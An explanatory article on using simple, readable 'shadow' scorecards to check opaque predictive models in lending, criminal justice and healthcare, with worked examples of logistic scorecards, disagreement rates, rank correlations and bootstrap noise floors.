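# Shadow models: using simple, transparent models to challenge opaque ones in high-stakes decisions

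## What is a shadow model, and what problem does it address?

A shadow model is a simple predictive model that an institution runs alongside an opaque model to check the opaque model's outputs. The people who run the shadow model can read it and see how it produces its scores. Staff still act on the opaque model's scores, but the shadow model scores the same cases, and if the scores differ systematically, the institution has a reason to examine both models more closely. Most uses involve predictions from records, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will deteriorate, or a defendant will be arrested again.

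### Answering for a model one cannot read

Institutions buy many of the models they depend on, but buying a model does not transfer responsibility to the seller. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, repeated in October 2026 that firms remain responsible for consumer outcomes when they use AI-supported tools, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. US bank regulators take a similar position in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, under which the principles of model risk management apply even when a vendor withholds its code, data and method.

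A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), gives a rough idea of how common the situation is. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. These figures describe only the 105 firms that gave detailed answers.

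The user of an opaque model may miss something quite basic. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to adjust for it themselves. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks many judges may not know this. The tool also needs more than 130 factors. If the people who enter them make a mistake 1% of the time, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the final score cannot tell which ones.

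### Opaque and readable models

A model is opaque to a user who cannot inspect or follow how it works, whether because it is too complicated for any human to follow, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Opacity therefore depends on who is looking. A three-line rule that a vendor keeps secret, for example, is opaque to the hospital that buys the scores but not to the vendor. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, treat such secrecy as a design goal. They propose a way to give each user a completely faithful reason for a decision while revealing as little as possible of the overall rule, so that a rival cannot copy it.

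"Interpretable", the usual technical word for readable, is harder to define, and *Beyond Explainability* (2025) counts its ambiguity among the basic problems of the field. Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition. Usually, the designer of an interpretable model has constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. The model may use only a handful of inputs, since people can hold about seven things in mind at once. It may force the predicted risk to rise whenever a particular input rises, or build the prediction as a sum of separate parts. For a shadow model, a sufficient working test is whether the staff who run it can trace any score back to the inputs and identify the ones that raised or lowered it.

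That test covers the inputs as well as the formula, because a short formula is not much help if nobody can say what its terms mean. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) draw on their experience of managing model risk in banks. They recommend inputs with a clear relation to the outcome, such as the ratio of debt to income, over raw financial data.

### Replacing, explaining, challenging

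An institution can replace a model it cannot interpret with a simple, transparent one. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions because simple models often predict about as well as complex ones from structured records. Replacement solves the problem, but many institutions cannot carry it out. A court or hospital department may have no say over what its parent body buys. Vendors also have little commercial reason to offer a rule that any customer could write on a card, and Rudin thinks only policy can change this.

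Explaining an opaque model after the fact leaves it in place. The term "explanation" most commonly refers to a separate, simpler model that reproduces most of the opaque model's behaviour. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, a checklist from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reserves such "supplementary" tools for black boxes and says that a firm can draw explanations directly from regressions and rule-based systems.

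The supplementary tools' explanations do not fully match the opaque model; if they did, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user rarely knows which cases those are. Rudin adds that even an explanation whose outputs match the original's almost perfectly may use completely different inputs. Poor explanations can also give users an illusion of understanding and too much confidence in a flawed model, a risk that *Beyond Explainability* draws from recent literature.

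To challenge an opaque model, an institution builds a second, readable model, runs it on the same cases and studies where the two disagree. The second model doesn't have to imitate the first, and neither is assumed to be correct. Suppose a vendor's model rates self-employed borrowers as far riskier than the lender's own scorecard does. The vendor's model may have picked up a real pattern that the scorecard is too simple to capture, the vendor may have trained it on a very different population, or a data field may be arriving empty. The lender can't tell which from the disagreement alone, but it knows where to look.

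A successful challenge achieves less than an explanation promises, since it can succeed without anyone learning how the opaque model works. Rudin's objection that explanation models give staff two models to troubleshoot also applies to shadow models, though the extra burden is probably small for a scorecard of ten or twelve inputs. However, in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants described the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings as untenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex AI, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. They were mainly discussing generative and agentic systems, but the argument applies to any model that its user cannot follow.

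### Two kinds of shadow model, and other uses of the name

Shadow models differ in what they predict. An outcome model is trained on what actually happened, such as whether each loan was repaid, and provides a second opinion about the borrowers. A mimic model is trained to reproduce the opaque model's scores and provides a readable approximation of that model. It is built the same way as an after-the-fact explanation and has the same weaknesses. It becomes a shadow model when the institution uses it to raise questions rather than to explain how the opaque model works.

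"Shadow model" is not a settled term for either kind. Bankers speak of benchmarking and of challenger models, while machine-learning researchers speak of mimic or surrogate models. The phrase has been used before in a similar sense. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) mentions "shadow models" that match a model's outputs in an interpretable way, as one option for model creators who want to understand their models. *Interpretability of Blackbox Machine Learning Models through Dataview Extraction* (2020) uses the phrase for a second model trained to imitate a black box. Both usages refer to mimic models. The broader sense, which includes outcome models, is less common.

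"Shadow model" and similar terms have other meanings elsewhere. In privacy research, a shadow model is an imitation of a target model that an attacker trains to work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) traces this method to Shokri and colleagues. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) defines "shadow mode", or shadow deployment, as running a new model alongside live work before launch without showing its outputs to decision-makers. In banks, a shadow model can also be a spreadsheet that staff rely on but never entered in the official inventory. Similarly, *AI Trust OS* (2026) uses "shadow AI" for systems that staff adopt without the knowledge or approval of those who oversee them.

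### How much the checker can see

What a shadow model can reveal depends on the checker's access to the opaque one. With the least access, the checker has only audit data, meaning the inputs for past cases, the opaque model's scores and, where known, the outcomes. The checker cannot change one input to see how the score would change. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes the common workaround of collecting input-output pairs from real use and training a mimic on them. The Markup, a news organisation, did this with Amazon listings, building a model that predicted product rankings. This approach is weak because the owner of the opaque system can always attribute an unwelcome finding to the mimic.

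With query access, a checker can run experiments by submitting chosen inputs, for instance through a vendor's online interface, and seeing the outputs. Adler and colleagues wanted to detect indirect influence on a decision, as when a lender ignores race but uses postcodes that largely track it. They alter a set of records as little as possible until the remaining inputs no longer predict race, then run the altered records through the unchanged model. The drop in accuracy is their estimate of how much the model relied on race, directly or through a stand-in. Because they process the inputs one at a time, they cannot guarantee that they have removed all of race's influence. A checker can also use query access to generate training data for an imitation of the model. *Interpretability of Blackbox Machine Learning Models through Dataview Extraction* reports that, in most of its cases, imitations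 matched the target more closely when trained on such synthetic records than when trained on the target's own training data. The method worked less well for records with many inputs or many possible outcomes.

Internal access means that the checker can inspect code, parameters, training data or documentation. A checker may get only some of these, as when a vendor describes its development data but refuses to show the code. A complicated model can also remain hard to understand with internal access. A checker who has every parameter of a large neural network still cannot usefully follow its arithmetic, but can at least find out what data went into it and which inputs it receives.

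### A lender with 10,000 loans

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a lender has made 10,000 loans, and the borrowers defaulted on 2,000 of them. The lender uses two models, each of which labels every loan as likely to default or not. One is a scorecard that the lender's own analysts built. The other is an opaque model from a vendor, perhaps of the XGBoost type, which combines many small decision trees. According to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, such models have become a standard choice in credit scoring, which the European Union's AI Act classes as a high-risk use.

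The analysts trained the scorecard on outcomes. They took past loans whose fate they knew and let a statistical procedure find the weights that best separated the defaults from the rest. The usual procedure is logistic regression. It works with the odds of default, meaning the probability p that the borrower defaults divided by the probability that the borrower repays, and sets the logarithm of those odds equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

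log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is an input, such as the number of missed payments in the past year, and each b is the weight the procedure finds for it. Across the whole book, the odds of default are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1 to 4. If a missed payment has a weight of 0.69, it doubles the odds, because 0.69 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2. A borrower whose odds would otherwise be 1 to 4 then has odds of 1 to 2, and the probability of default rises from 20% to about 33%. A points scorecard uses the same sum with rounder numbers. The analysts might let 20 points represent a doubling of the odds, so that a missed payment takes 20 points off the score and a clerk can add up the total by hand.

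Logistic regression gives each input a straight-line effect on the log-odds, so the third missed payment counts as much as the first. An additive model also sums one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve, and analysts can plot every curve. For example, risk might fall steeply over the first two years that a customer holds an account and then level off. Some additive models also include contributions for pairs of inputs, which analysts can draw as heat maps.

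All of these models produce a probability or a score, which the lender turns into a label by choosing a cut-off. Calibration and AUC are two common measures of how good the scores are before the lender applies the cut-off. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often loans actually default, so about one in ten of the loans it gives a 10% chance of default should default. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen loan that defaulted has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen loan that did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. The lender's book contains 2,000 × 8,000 such pairs, or 16 million, and a model with an AUC of 0.75 and no ties puts 12 million of them in the right order.

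A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the vendor halved every probability its model produced, the order of the loans would stay the same and so would the AUC, but the lender would expect half as many defaults as it should. A model that gave every loan a 20% chance of default would match the overall default rate exactly but have an AUC of 0.5, because it would rank no borrower as riskier than another.

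## How is a shadow model built so that the comparison means something?

Before the lender's analysts fit a scorecard to the 10,000 loans, they have to decide how closely it should resemble the vendor's model. If the two share a target, training data and inputs, a disagreement comes mostly from the form of the models, and the analysts can interpret it fairly easily. But the comparison wouldn't show a fault in the target or the data, because it would affect both models alike. A separate team working from other records, with its own assumptions about what makes a borrower risky, could expose such a fault. But if its scorecard disagreed with the vendor's model, any of those differences might be the reason. Most of the choices below involve this trade-off between comparability and independence.

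### What the model predicts

The choice of target, meaning what the model predicts, matters most. For example, US health systems use risk scores to pick patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex needs. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a single academic medical centre. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest future need for care, but the algorithm predicted their future costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses this case to illustrate "label bias", the use of a biased stand-in for the outcome one wants to predict.

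Sicker patients generally cost more, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* points out, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had lower costs partly because they had less access, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than their health warranted. By the study's estimate, removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate algorithm, though the findings may not apply to other implementations.

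If the hospital had trained a shadow model on cost, the model would have given low scores to the same Black patients, and its accuracy in predicting cost would have seemed to confirm those scores. A shadow model trained on a measure of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions that need treatment in the following year, would have ranked many of those patients higher. The hospital could also have trained two scorecards on the same patients and inputs, one to predict cost and one to predict illness. Because only the target differs, any systematic gap between their scores would show the effect of choosing one target over the other. The illness measure would also need checking, because patients with poor access to care receive fewer diagnoses.

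The lender faces a milder version of this problem. If the vendor counts a loan as in default after 90 days without payment and the lender counts only loans it has written off, the vendor's probabilities will be higher even if both models rank borrowers identically.

### Outcomes, scores or expert rules

An outcome model helps the lender check whether the vendor's scores fit what borrowers later did. It can reveal groups whose risk the vendor's model seems to overstate or understate. It needs loans old enough to have known results, and any flaw in how the lender recorded those results will affect the model.

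A mimic model needs only the inputs and the vendor's scores, so the lender can build one before any loan has matured. It might show that self-employed applicants score 30 points lower than similar employees. It can't show whether their repayment record justifies this, and the inputs it relies on may not be the ones the opaque model relies on. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Race may have improved the linear model's predictions by making up for curved relationships that the model could not represent. Tan and colleagues train both a mimic and an outcome model on the same records and compare them.

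The lender can also ask experienced underwriters to write down rules, such as referring any applicant whose repayments would take more than 40% of income. This requires neither past outcomes nor the vendor's scores. The rules can reveal where the opaque model departs from what underwriters believe, for instance if its predicted risk falls as missed payments rise. They are a weak basis for deciding whether the model or the underwriters are right, because underwriters may share an old prejudice and most such rules give no probability to compare.

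### Which cases have outcomes

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant is arrested again only if a judge releases them. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it can badly bias a model trained on these outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants had missed two or more payments in the past year, and 400 of them would have defaulted if they had all received loans. Branch managers approved only the 100 whose circumstances they knew to be sound, and 10 of those defaulted. The lender's records then show a 10% default rate for people with two or more missed payments, half the average across all its loans. A scorecard fitted to those records could award points for missing payments, unless the records also included what the managers knew. A vendor's model trained on data from many lenders might put the risk at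 40%, and the disagreement would expose the weakness in the scorecard. If the vendor had trained its model on this lender's loans instead, the two models might well agree and both underestimate the risk for new applicants with missed payments.

Credit analysts can use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, but these methods rely on assumptions because nobody observed those applicants' outcomes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists reject inference among the field's characteristic challenges. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but a court can hardly release defendants at random. At a minimum, the analysts should record which kinds of applicant appear among the approved loans, because both models' predictions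 may be unreliable for other kinds.

Hospitals have a related difficulty, since a high score can change the outcome. If staff treat a patient because of the score and the patient recovers, the score looks like a false alarm in the record.

The analysts also need to test the scorecard on loans kept out of training, preferably the most recent ones. A random split puts loans from the same period in both the training and test sets, which can hide a change in the economy or in the kind of people who apply.

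### Which inputs it uses

If the vendor's model uses bank transactions and the scorecard does not, the two may disagree only because the vendor has more information about some borrowers. Using only shared inputs rules this out, but it also means the scorecard can't reveal useful inputs that the vendor left out. An expert can also review a short list of inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, as a clinician reading the list would probably notice. They identify patients who use a lot of health care.

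Two models given identical inputs can still rely on different information. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several types of model to a loan dataset with 23 inputs from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. They then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error measure by 18% for boosted trees, the family XGBoost belongs to, but by only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit in use raised it by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression. Yet the models predicted default about equally well. This is an example of model multiplicity, where several models are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. The weights in the lender's scorecard are therefore poor evidence of what the vendor's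 model relies on.

### A scorecard worked by hand

Suppose the lender's analysts choose a points scorecard with four inputs. As before, losing 20 points doubles the odds of default, and a score of 100 corresponds to the loan book's average odds of 1 to 4. An applicant with one missed payment, debts of 45% of income, five years as a customer and three recent credit applications would score as follows.

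| Input | Points | This applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 100 for everyone | | 100 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −20 for each | One | −20 |
| Debt as a share of income | +12 below 20%; 0 from 20% to 40%; −16 above 40% | 45% | −16 |
| Time as a customer | −10 under two years; +6 otherwise | Five years | +6 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 0 for none or one; −10 for two or more | Three | −10 |
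| **Total** | | | **60** |

The applicant is 40 points below 100, so the odds of default double twice, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability of default is 50%. If the vendor's model gives the same person a 15% chance of default, a clerk can check each line of the scorecard against the file. If the missed payment turns out to be a recording error, the score rises to 80 and the probability falls to about 33%, which is closer to the vendor's figure but still above it.

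Real scorecards of this kind don't have to be much longer. Rudin and colleagues show one for the FICO data that adds up points for 11 inputs, which a computer found in about three seconds. Their decision tree with seven end points classified about 72% of loans correctly, close to the accuracy of the best opaque models they tried.

It is hard to predict which readable form will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, additive models that build their curves from many small trees, were among the best when the target was a quantity. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default or rearrest, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict it. The lender should therefore try several forms on its own loans.

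### How accurate does it have to be?

If the scorecard predicts much worse than the vendor's model, most of their disagreements may be the scorecard's mistakes. This problem is more serious the more accuracy an institution gives up for readability.

Rudin argues that transparent models can often replace opaque ones with no loss of accuracy, at least for structured records with meaningful inputs. She reports that COMPAS predicts rearrest no more accurately than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. She also reports that when her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and refitting the models, which is easier with a readable model.

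Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Whether someone is arrested again or falls ill depends partly on chance events that no record contains. This noise can increase the variance of a model's errors. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and each wrong prediction counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Higher variance leaves more room for a model to do well on its training data and badly on new cases. The main term in the paper's bound on the gap between training and new performance grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it would be about 46% larger, other things being equal.

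An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and move to a simpler type, such as a shallower decision tree. Semenova and colleagues then look at the set of models f that do nearly as well as the best one of their type:

error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. In 19 datasets, a larger fraction of models met this standard among the simpler types than among the complex ones, and the paper proves the same for decision trees under certain assumptions. If good models are that common, there is a fair chance that some are even simpler.

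The argument gives reason to expect accurate simple models where outcomes are noisy, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. It is weaker where chance plays a small part and the pattern is complicated. Semenova and colleagues find that more noise tends to make the predictions of near-best models differ more. The conditions that favour an accurate scorecard therefore also lead it to disagree with the opaque model on individual borrowers, even when neither model has a fault.

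More recent comparisons are less favourable to the simplest models. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods, including tabular foundation models, on 14 loan datasets. A developer trains such a model on many tables, often artificial ones, and a lender then supplies its own past loans as examples instead of training a new model. The table compares AUCs from this study with those Rudin and colleagues found on the FICO data.

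| Model | FICO data (Rudin and colleagues) | Mean of 14 loan datasets (Baesens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.715 |
| Additive model | 0.806 | Not tested |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 0.725 (XGBoost), 0.750 (CatBoost) |
| Tabular foundation model | Not tested | 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |

On the FICO data, the differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, so the additive model's lead means little. Across the 14 datasets, CatBoost beats logistic regression by 0.035, which would put about 560,000 more of the 16 million pairs of loans in the lender's book in the right order. XGBoost beats logistic regression by only 0.011 and trails CatBoost by 0.024, so the choice of boosting software can matter more than the choice between trees and a simple formula.

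The gap also depends on the data. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the datasets to 750 loans each, CatBoost led logistic regression by only 0.677 to 0.673. When they removed defaults from six datasets until defaults made up only 0.25% of the loans, logistic regression scored higher, 0.689 to 0.683. TabPFN-3 did better than both in each test.

Foundation models also tend to score higher than boosted trees on benchmarks outside lending. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. The size of the lead varies, though. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo ratings, which measure how often one method beats another. On the 98 classification datasets of BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes predictions for later periods and new groups, the foundation model TabICLv2 scores 1,176 and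 a tuned version of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, scores 1,169. By the formula in *TabPFN-3* (2026), where a 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

The results from Baesens and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that a plain logistic regression will match the best opaque model, but they don't quite refute Rudin. Her claim concerns analysts who study a readable model and improve the data, whereas Baesens and colleagues prepared every dataset with largely the same automatic steps. They also tested no additive model, so their results can't show how much allowing curved effects would narrow the gap. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) tries to make foundation models more readable by turning each prediction into a weighted average of past outcomes. On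 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing ones. A lender could see which past borrowers influenced a score, but not which of the applicant's details raised or lowered it, so the method falls short as a readable shadow model.

How accurate a shadow model needs to be depends on the kind of disagreement being examined. In the study by Baesens and colleagues, logistic regression ranked borrowers worse than TabPFN-3, but its average predicted default rate was off by only 0.08 percentage points. This is partly because the standard fitting procedure makes the predicted defaults in the training data add up to the actual number. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets. The average shortfall was 1.42 percentage points, or 142 defaults in a book of 10,000 loans, which a lender could have caught with a mediocre scorecard.

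To question how the vendor's model ranks particular borrowers, the analysts should compare both models on the same held-out loans, overall and within the group in dispute. If the scorecard performs worse overall but equally well on self-employed borrowers, disagreements about them still deserve attention. If it performs worse on them too, the analysts should first try improving the scorecard with curves, pairs of inputs or better data.

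### Freezing the version

The analysts should freeze the scorecard before they look at where it disagrees with the vendor's model. If they adjust it afterwards, they may remove a difference that matters or create one that suits them. To freeze it, they should save the points, the cut-off, the data extract and the code that prepared the inputs, and record the date.

The analysts also need to know which version of the opaque model produced each score. Baesens and colleagues warn that an external model can change through new parameters, software or service updates without the lender redeveloping anything. A lender using a foundation model can also change the scores by supplying different past loans as examples. If the vendor does not announce its updates, a lender with query access can submit the same few hundred records every month and see whether the scores change. When the scorecard needs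 refitting, the analysts can run the old and new versions together for a while to separate the effect of their own changes from that of a change in the vendor's model.

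## How is divergence measured, and when is it structural?

The lender now has two predictions for each of its 10,000 loans, one from the frozen scorecard and one from the vendor's model. It can measure the gap between them in several ways, and models that look nearly identical on one measure may disagree about many borrowers on another. Starting with the coarse measures makes sense because a difference in scale can distort the finer ones.

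### Scale

The crudest measure is the average gap between the two probabilities. If pᵢ is the vendor's probability of default for loan i, qᵢ is the scorecard's and n is the number of loans, then:

mean difference = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

If the vendor's default probabilities average 23% and the scorecard's average 20%, the vendor's model predicts 300 more defaults in a book of 10,000 loans, possibly because the vendor defines default differently or trained its model on riskier borrowers. The models can still disagree on individual loans when the mean difference is zero, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The mean absolute difference, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' probabilities for loan i and n is the number of loans, avoids this.

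Many opaque models produce a score rather than a probability, so analysts must first put both models on the same scale. They can calculate the actual default rate at each level of the vendor's score and fit a curve that never falls as the score moves towards higher risk. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, needed this step for a Chicago police score that estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The actual risk was fairly flat for scores below 350 and then rose sharply. Treating equal steps in the score as equal steps in risk would have produced differences that came only from the scale. But the lender should record the uncorrected gap first, because the correction would also remove real faults from the comparison, such as probabilities that are all too high.

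### Order

Rank correlation ignores scale and compares only the order in which the models put the borrowers. For Spearman's version, the analysts rank all the loans by risk under each model and take dᵢ, the difference between the two ranks of loan i:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's version looks at every pair of loans. C is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders:

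τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both measures run from −1, for exactly reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose the scorecard ranks five borrowers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the vendor's model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by one, so Σ dᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite orders, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because a τ of 0.6 always means that the models agree on the order of 80% of pairs. Both formulas assume there are no ties, but a points scorecard produces many, so the analysts should use the tie-corrected versions in standard statistical software.

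Rank correlation gives the same weight to a swap between two very safe borrowers as to a swap that moves a borrower across the cut-off. The lender uses the cut-off to make decisions, so it also needs to measure how often the two models' decisions differ.

### Decisions

The disagreement rate d is the fraction of the n loans that the two models label differently. Knowing how accurate each model is narrows the range of possible values for d only a little.

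Each label has only two possible values, so the models disagree about a loan exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and b the share of loans that both get wrong. The first model is alone in its mistake on e₁ − b of the loans and the second on e₂ − b, which gives:

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of the two error rates, so d is at least the difference between them. It can't be negative either, so d is at most their sum:

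|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ e₁ + e₂

The disagreement rate can reach the upper limit if the error rates add up to no more than 1. Above that, some mistakes must overlap, and the limit becomes 2 − e₁ − e₂. Two models with error rates of 8% and 12% can disagree on anywhere from 4% to 20% of the lender's loans, which is 400 to 2,000 loans.

Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, compared COMPAS with a simple count of prior offences for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 66% of them and the count about 64%, so the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 70%. It was 32%, or nearly 2,000 people. By the formula above, both were wrong about roughly 19% of defendants, only COMPAS was wrong about 15%, and only the count was wrong about 17%. A court that looked only at accuracy might have thought it hardly mattered which one it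 used. Similarly, Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?* that when a vendor updates a model, the new version may treat some segments differently even though overall accuracy stays the same.

The disagreement rate also depends on the cut-offs. If one model flags 10% of loans as likely defaults and the other flags 30%, they must disagree on at least 20%, even if they rank the borrowers identically. Chouldechova and G'Sell limited this effect by choosing cut-offs at which COMPAS labelled 39% of defendants high-risk and the count labelled 42%. The lender should report the rate at the cut-offs it uses, and again at cut-offs that make both models flag the same number of loans.

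Some disagreements are also trivial. With a cut-off of 50%, predictions of 49% and 51% count as a disagreement, while 51% and 99% count as agreement. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare models, cites this sensitivity near the cut-off as a reason to compare scores as well as labels. The mean absolute difference measures how far apart two models' scores are on average.

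### Groups

Suppose the scorecard and the vendor's model disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 loans. The analysts split the loans by employment status and find the following.

| Borrowers | Loans | Disagreements | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| All others | 8,500 | 400 | 4.7% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,000** | **10%** |

The self-employed are 15% of borrowers but account for 60% of the disagreements. The overall disagreement rate of 10% describes neither group well, because the rate is 40% among the self-employed and about 5% among other borrowers.

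Sampling error can't explain the 35-percentage-point gap. The standard error of a rate r measured on n loans is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is about 1.3 points for the self-employed and 0.2 for everyone else.

The analysts should also count the disagreements in each direction. If the vendor's model flags 560 of the 600 and the scorecard flags the other 40, the vendor's model rates self-employed borrowers as riskier than the scorecard does. If the split is 300 to 300, the two models flag the same number of self-employed borrowers but choose different ones, perhaps because one of them uses better information about small businesses.

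A group can also have a high disagreement rate because many of its members are close to the cut-off. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research in which the predictions of equally accurate models varied most near the cut-off and disproportionately for people from minority groups. To check for this, the analysts can compare self-employed borrowers with employees who have the same scorecard total. If employees within ten points of the cut-off also have a 40% disagreement rate, self-employment probably isn't the reason for the disagreement.

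### Curves

The finest comparison looks at one input at a time. It requires two additive models on the same scale. The opaque model usually isn't additive, so Tan and colleagues use their mimic in its place and compare it with their outcome model. For each input j, they subtract one curve from the other:

difference at x = mimicⱼ(x) − outcomeⱼ(x)

A positive difference means that the input value is associated with more risk in the opaque model's scores, as far as the mimic reproduces them, than in the outcomes. On the log-odds scale, a difference of 0.69 for self-employment would mean that the mimic multiplies the odds of default by a factor twice as large as the outcome model does. Tan and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for these differences because a curve can be inaccurate where there are few records.

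A disagreement rate shows which borrowers the models treat differently, and the curves suggest which input is responsible. The curves are less reliable when inputs are correlated. If most self-employed borrowers also have irregular income, one model may assign the extra risk to employment status and the other to income, so both curves differ even though the total scores are close. The analysts should therefore look at differences in curves and scores together.

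### A noise floor

If the same analysts build two scorecards by the same method from slightly different samples of loans, the scorecards will disagree about some borrowers. A divergence between a shadow model and an opaque one is worth calling structural only if it is clearly larger than this disagreement. In practice, the lender can set three requirements: it can identify which borrowers or input values the divergence involves, the gap exceeds the effect of retraining by a margin that matters to the business, and the gap reappears in loans that were not used to find it. A divergence can meet all three requirements without either model being wrong.

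To measure the effect of retraining, the analysts draw a bootstrap sample of 10,000 loans from the book. They pick each loan at random and put it back before drawing the next, so some loans appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the scorecard on this sample, leave the frozen version unchanged, and repeat the process until they have ten refitted scorecards. All ten then label the same held-out loans. The scorecard's noise floor is the average disagreement rate across the 45 possible pairs of refitted scorecards. The analysts should calculate it separately for each group, because a scorecard may be stable for employees but unstable for the self-employed.

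They can do the same for a single borrower. If three of the ten scorecards flag her, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree about her, or 47%, so a disagreement about her between the vendor's model and the frozen scorecard means little. It would mean more if all ten scorecards had given her the same label.

The vendor's model also has a noise floor, but the lender can't retrain that model to measure it. The best the lender can do is train a similar model of its own, such as boosted trees, on the same bootstrap samples. Suppose the noise floors are as follows.

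| Borrowers | Disagreement with vendor | Scorecard's noise floor | Stand-in's noise floor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 40% | 6% | 9% | 25% |
| All others | 4.7% | 2% | 4% | None |

Subtracting both floors gives a cautious estimate of how much of the disagreement would persist. A model's typical label for a borrower is the one that most retrained versions of the model give. Whenever the scorecard and the vendor's model disagree, at least one of them has departed from its typical label or the two typical labels differ. The disagreement rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates of these three events. The noise floor is at least as large as the average rate at which a model departs from its typical label, so the subtraction leaves a low estimate of how often the typical labels differ. In this example, they differ for at least about 25% of self-employed borrowers.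 Among the other borrowers, retraining noise could account for all the disagreement.

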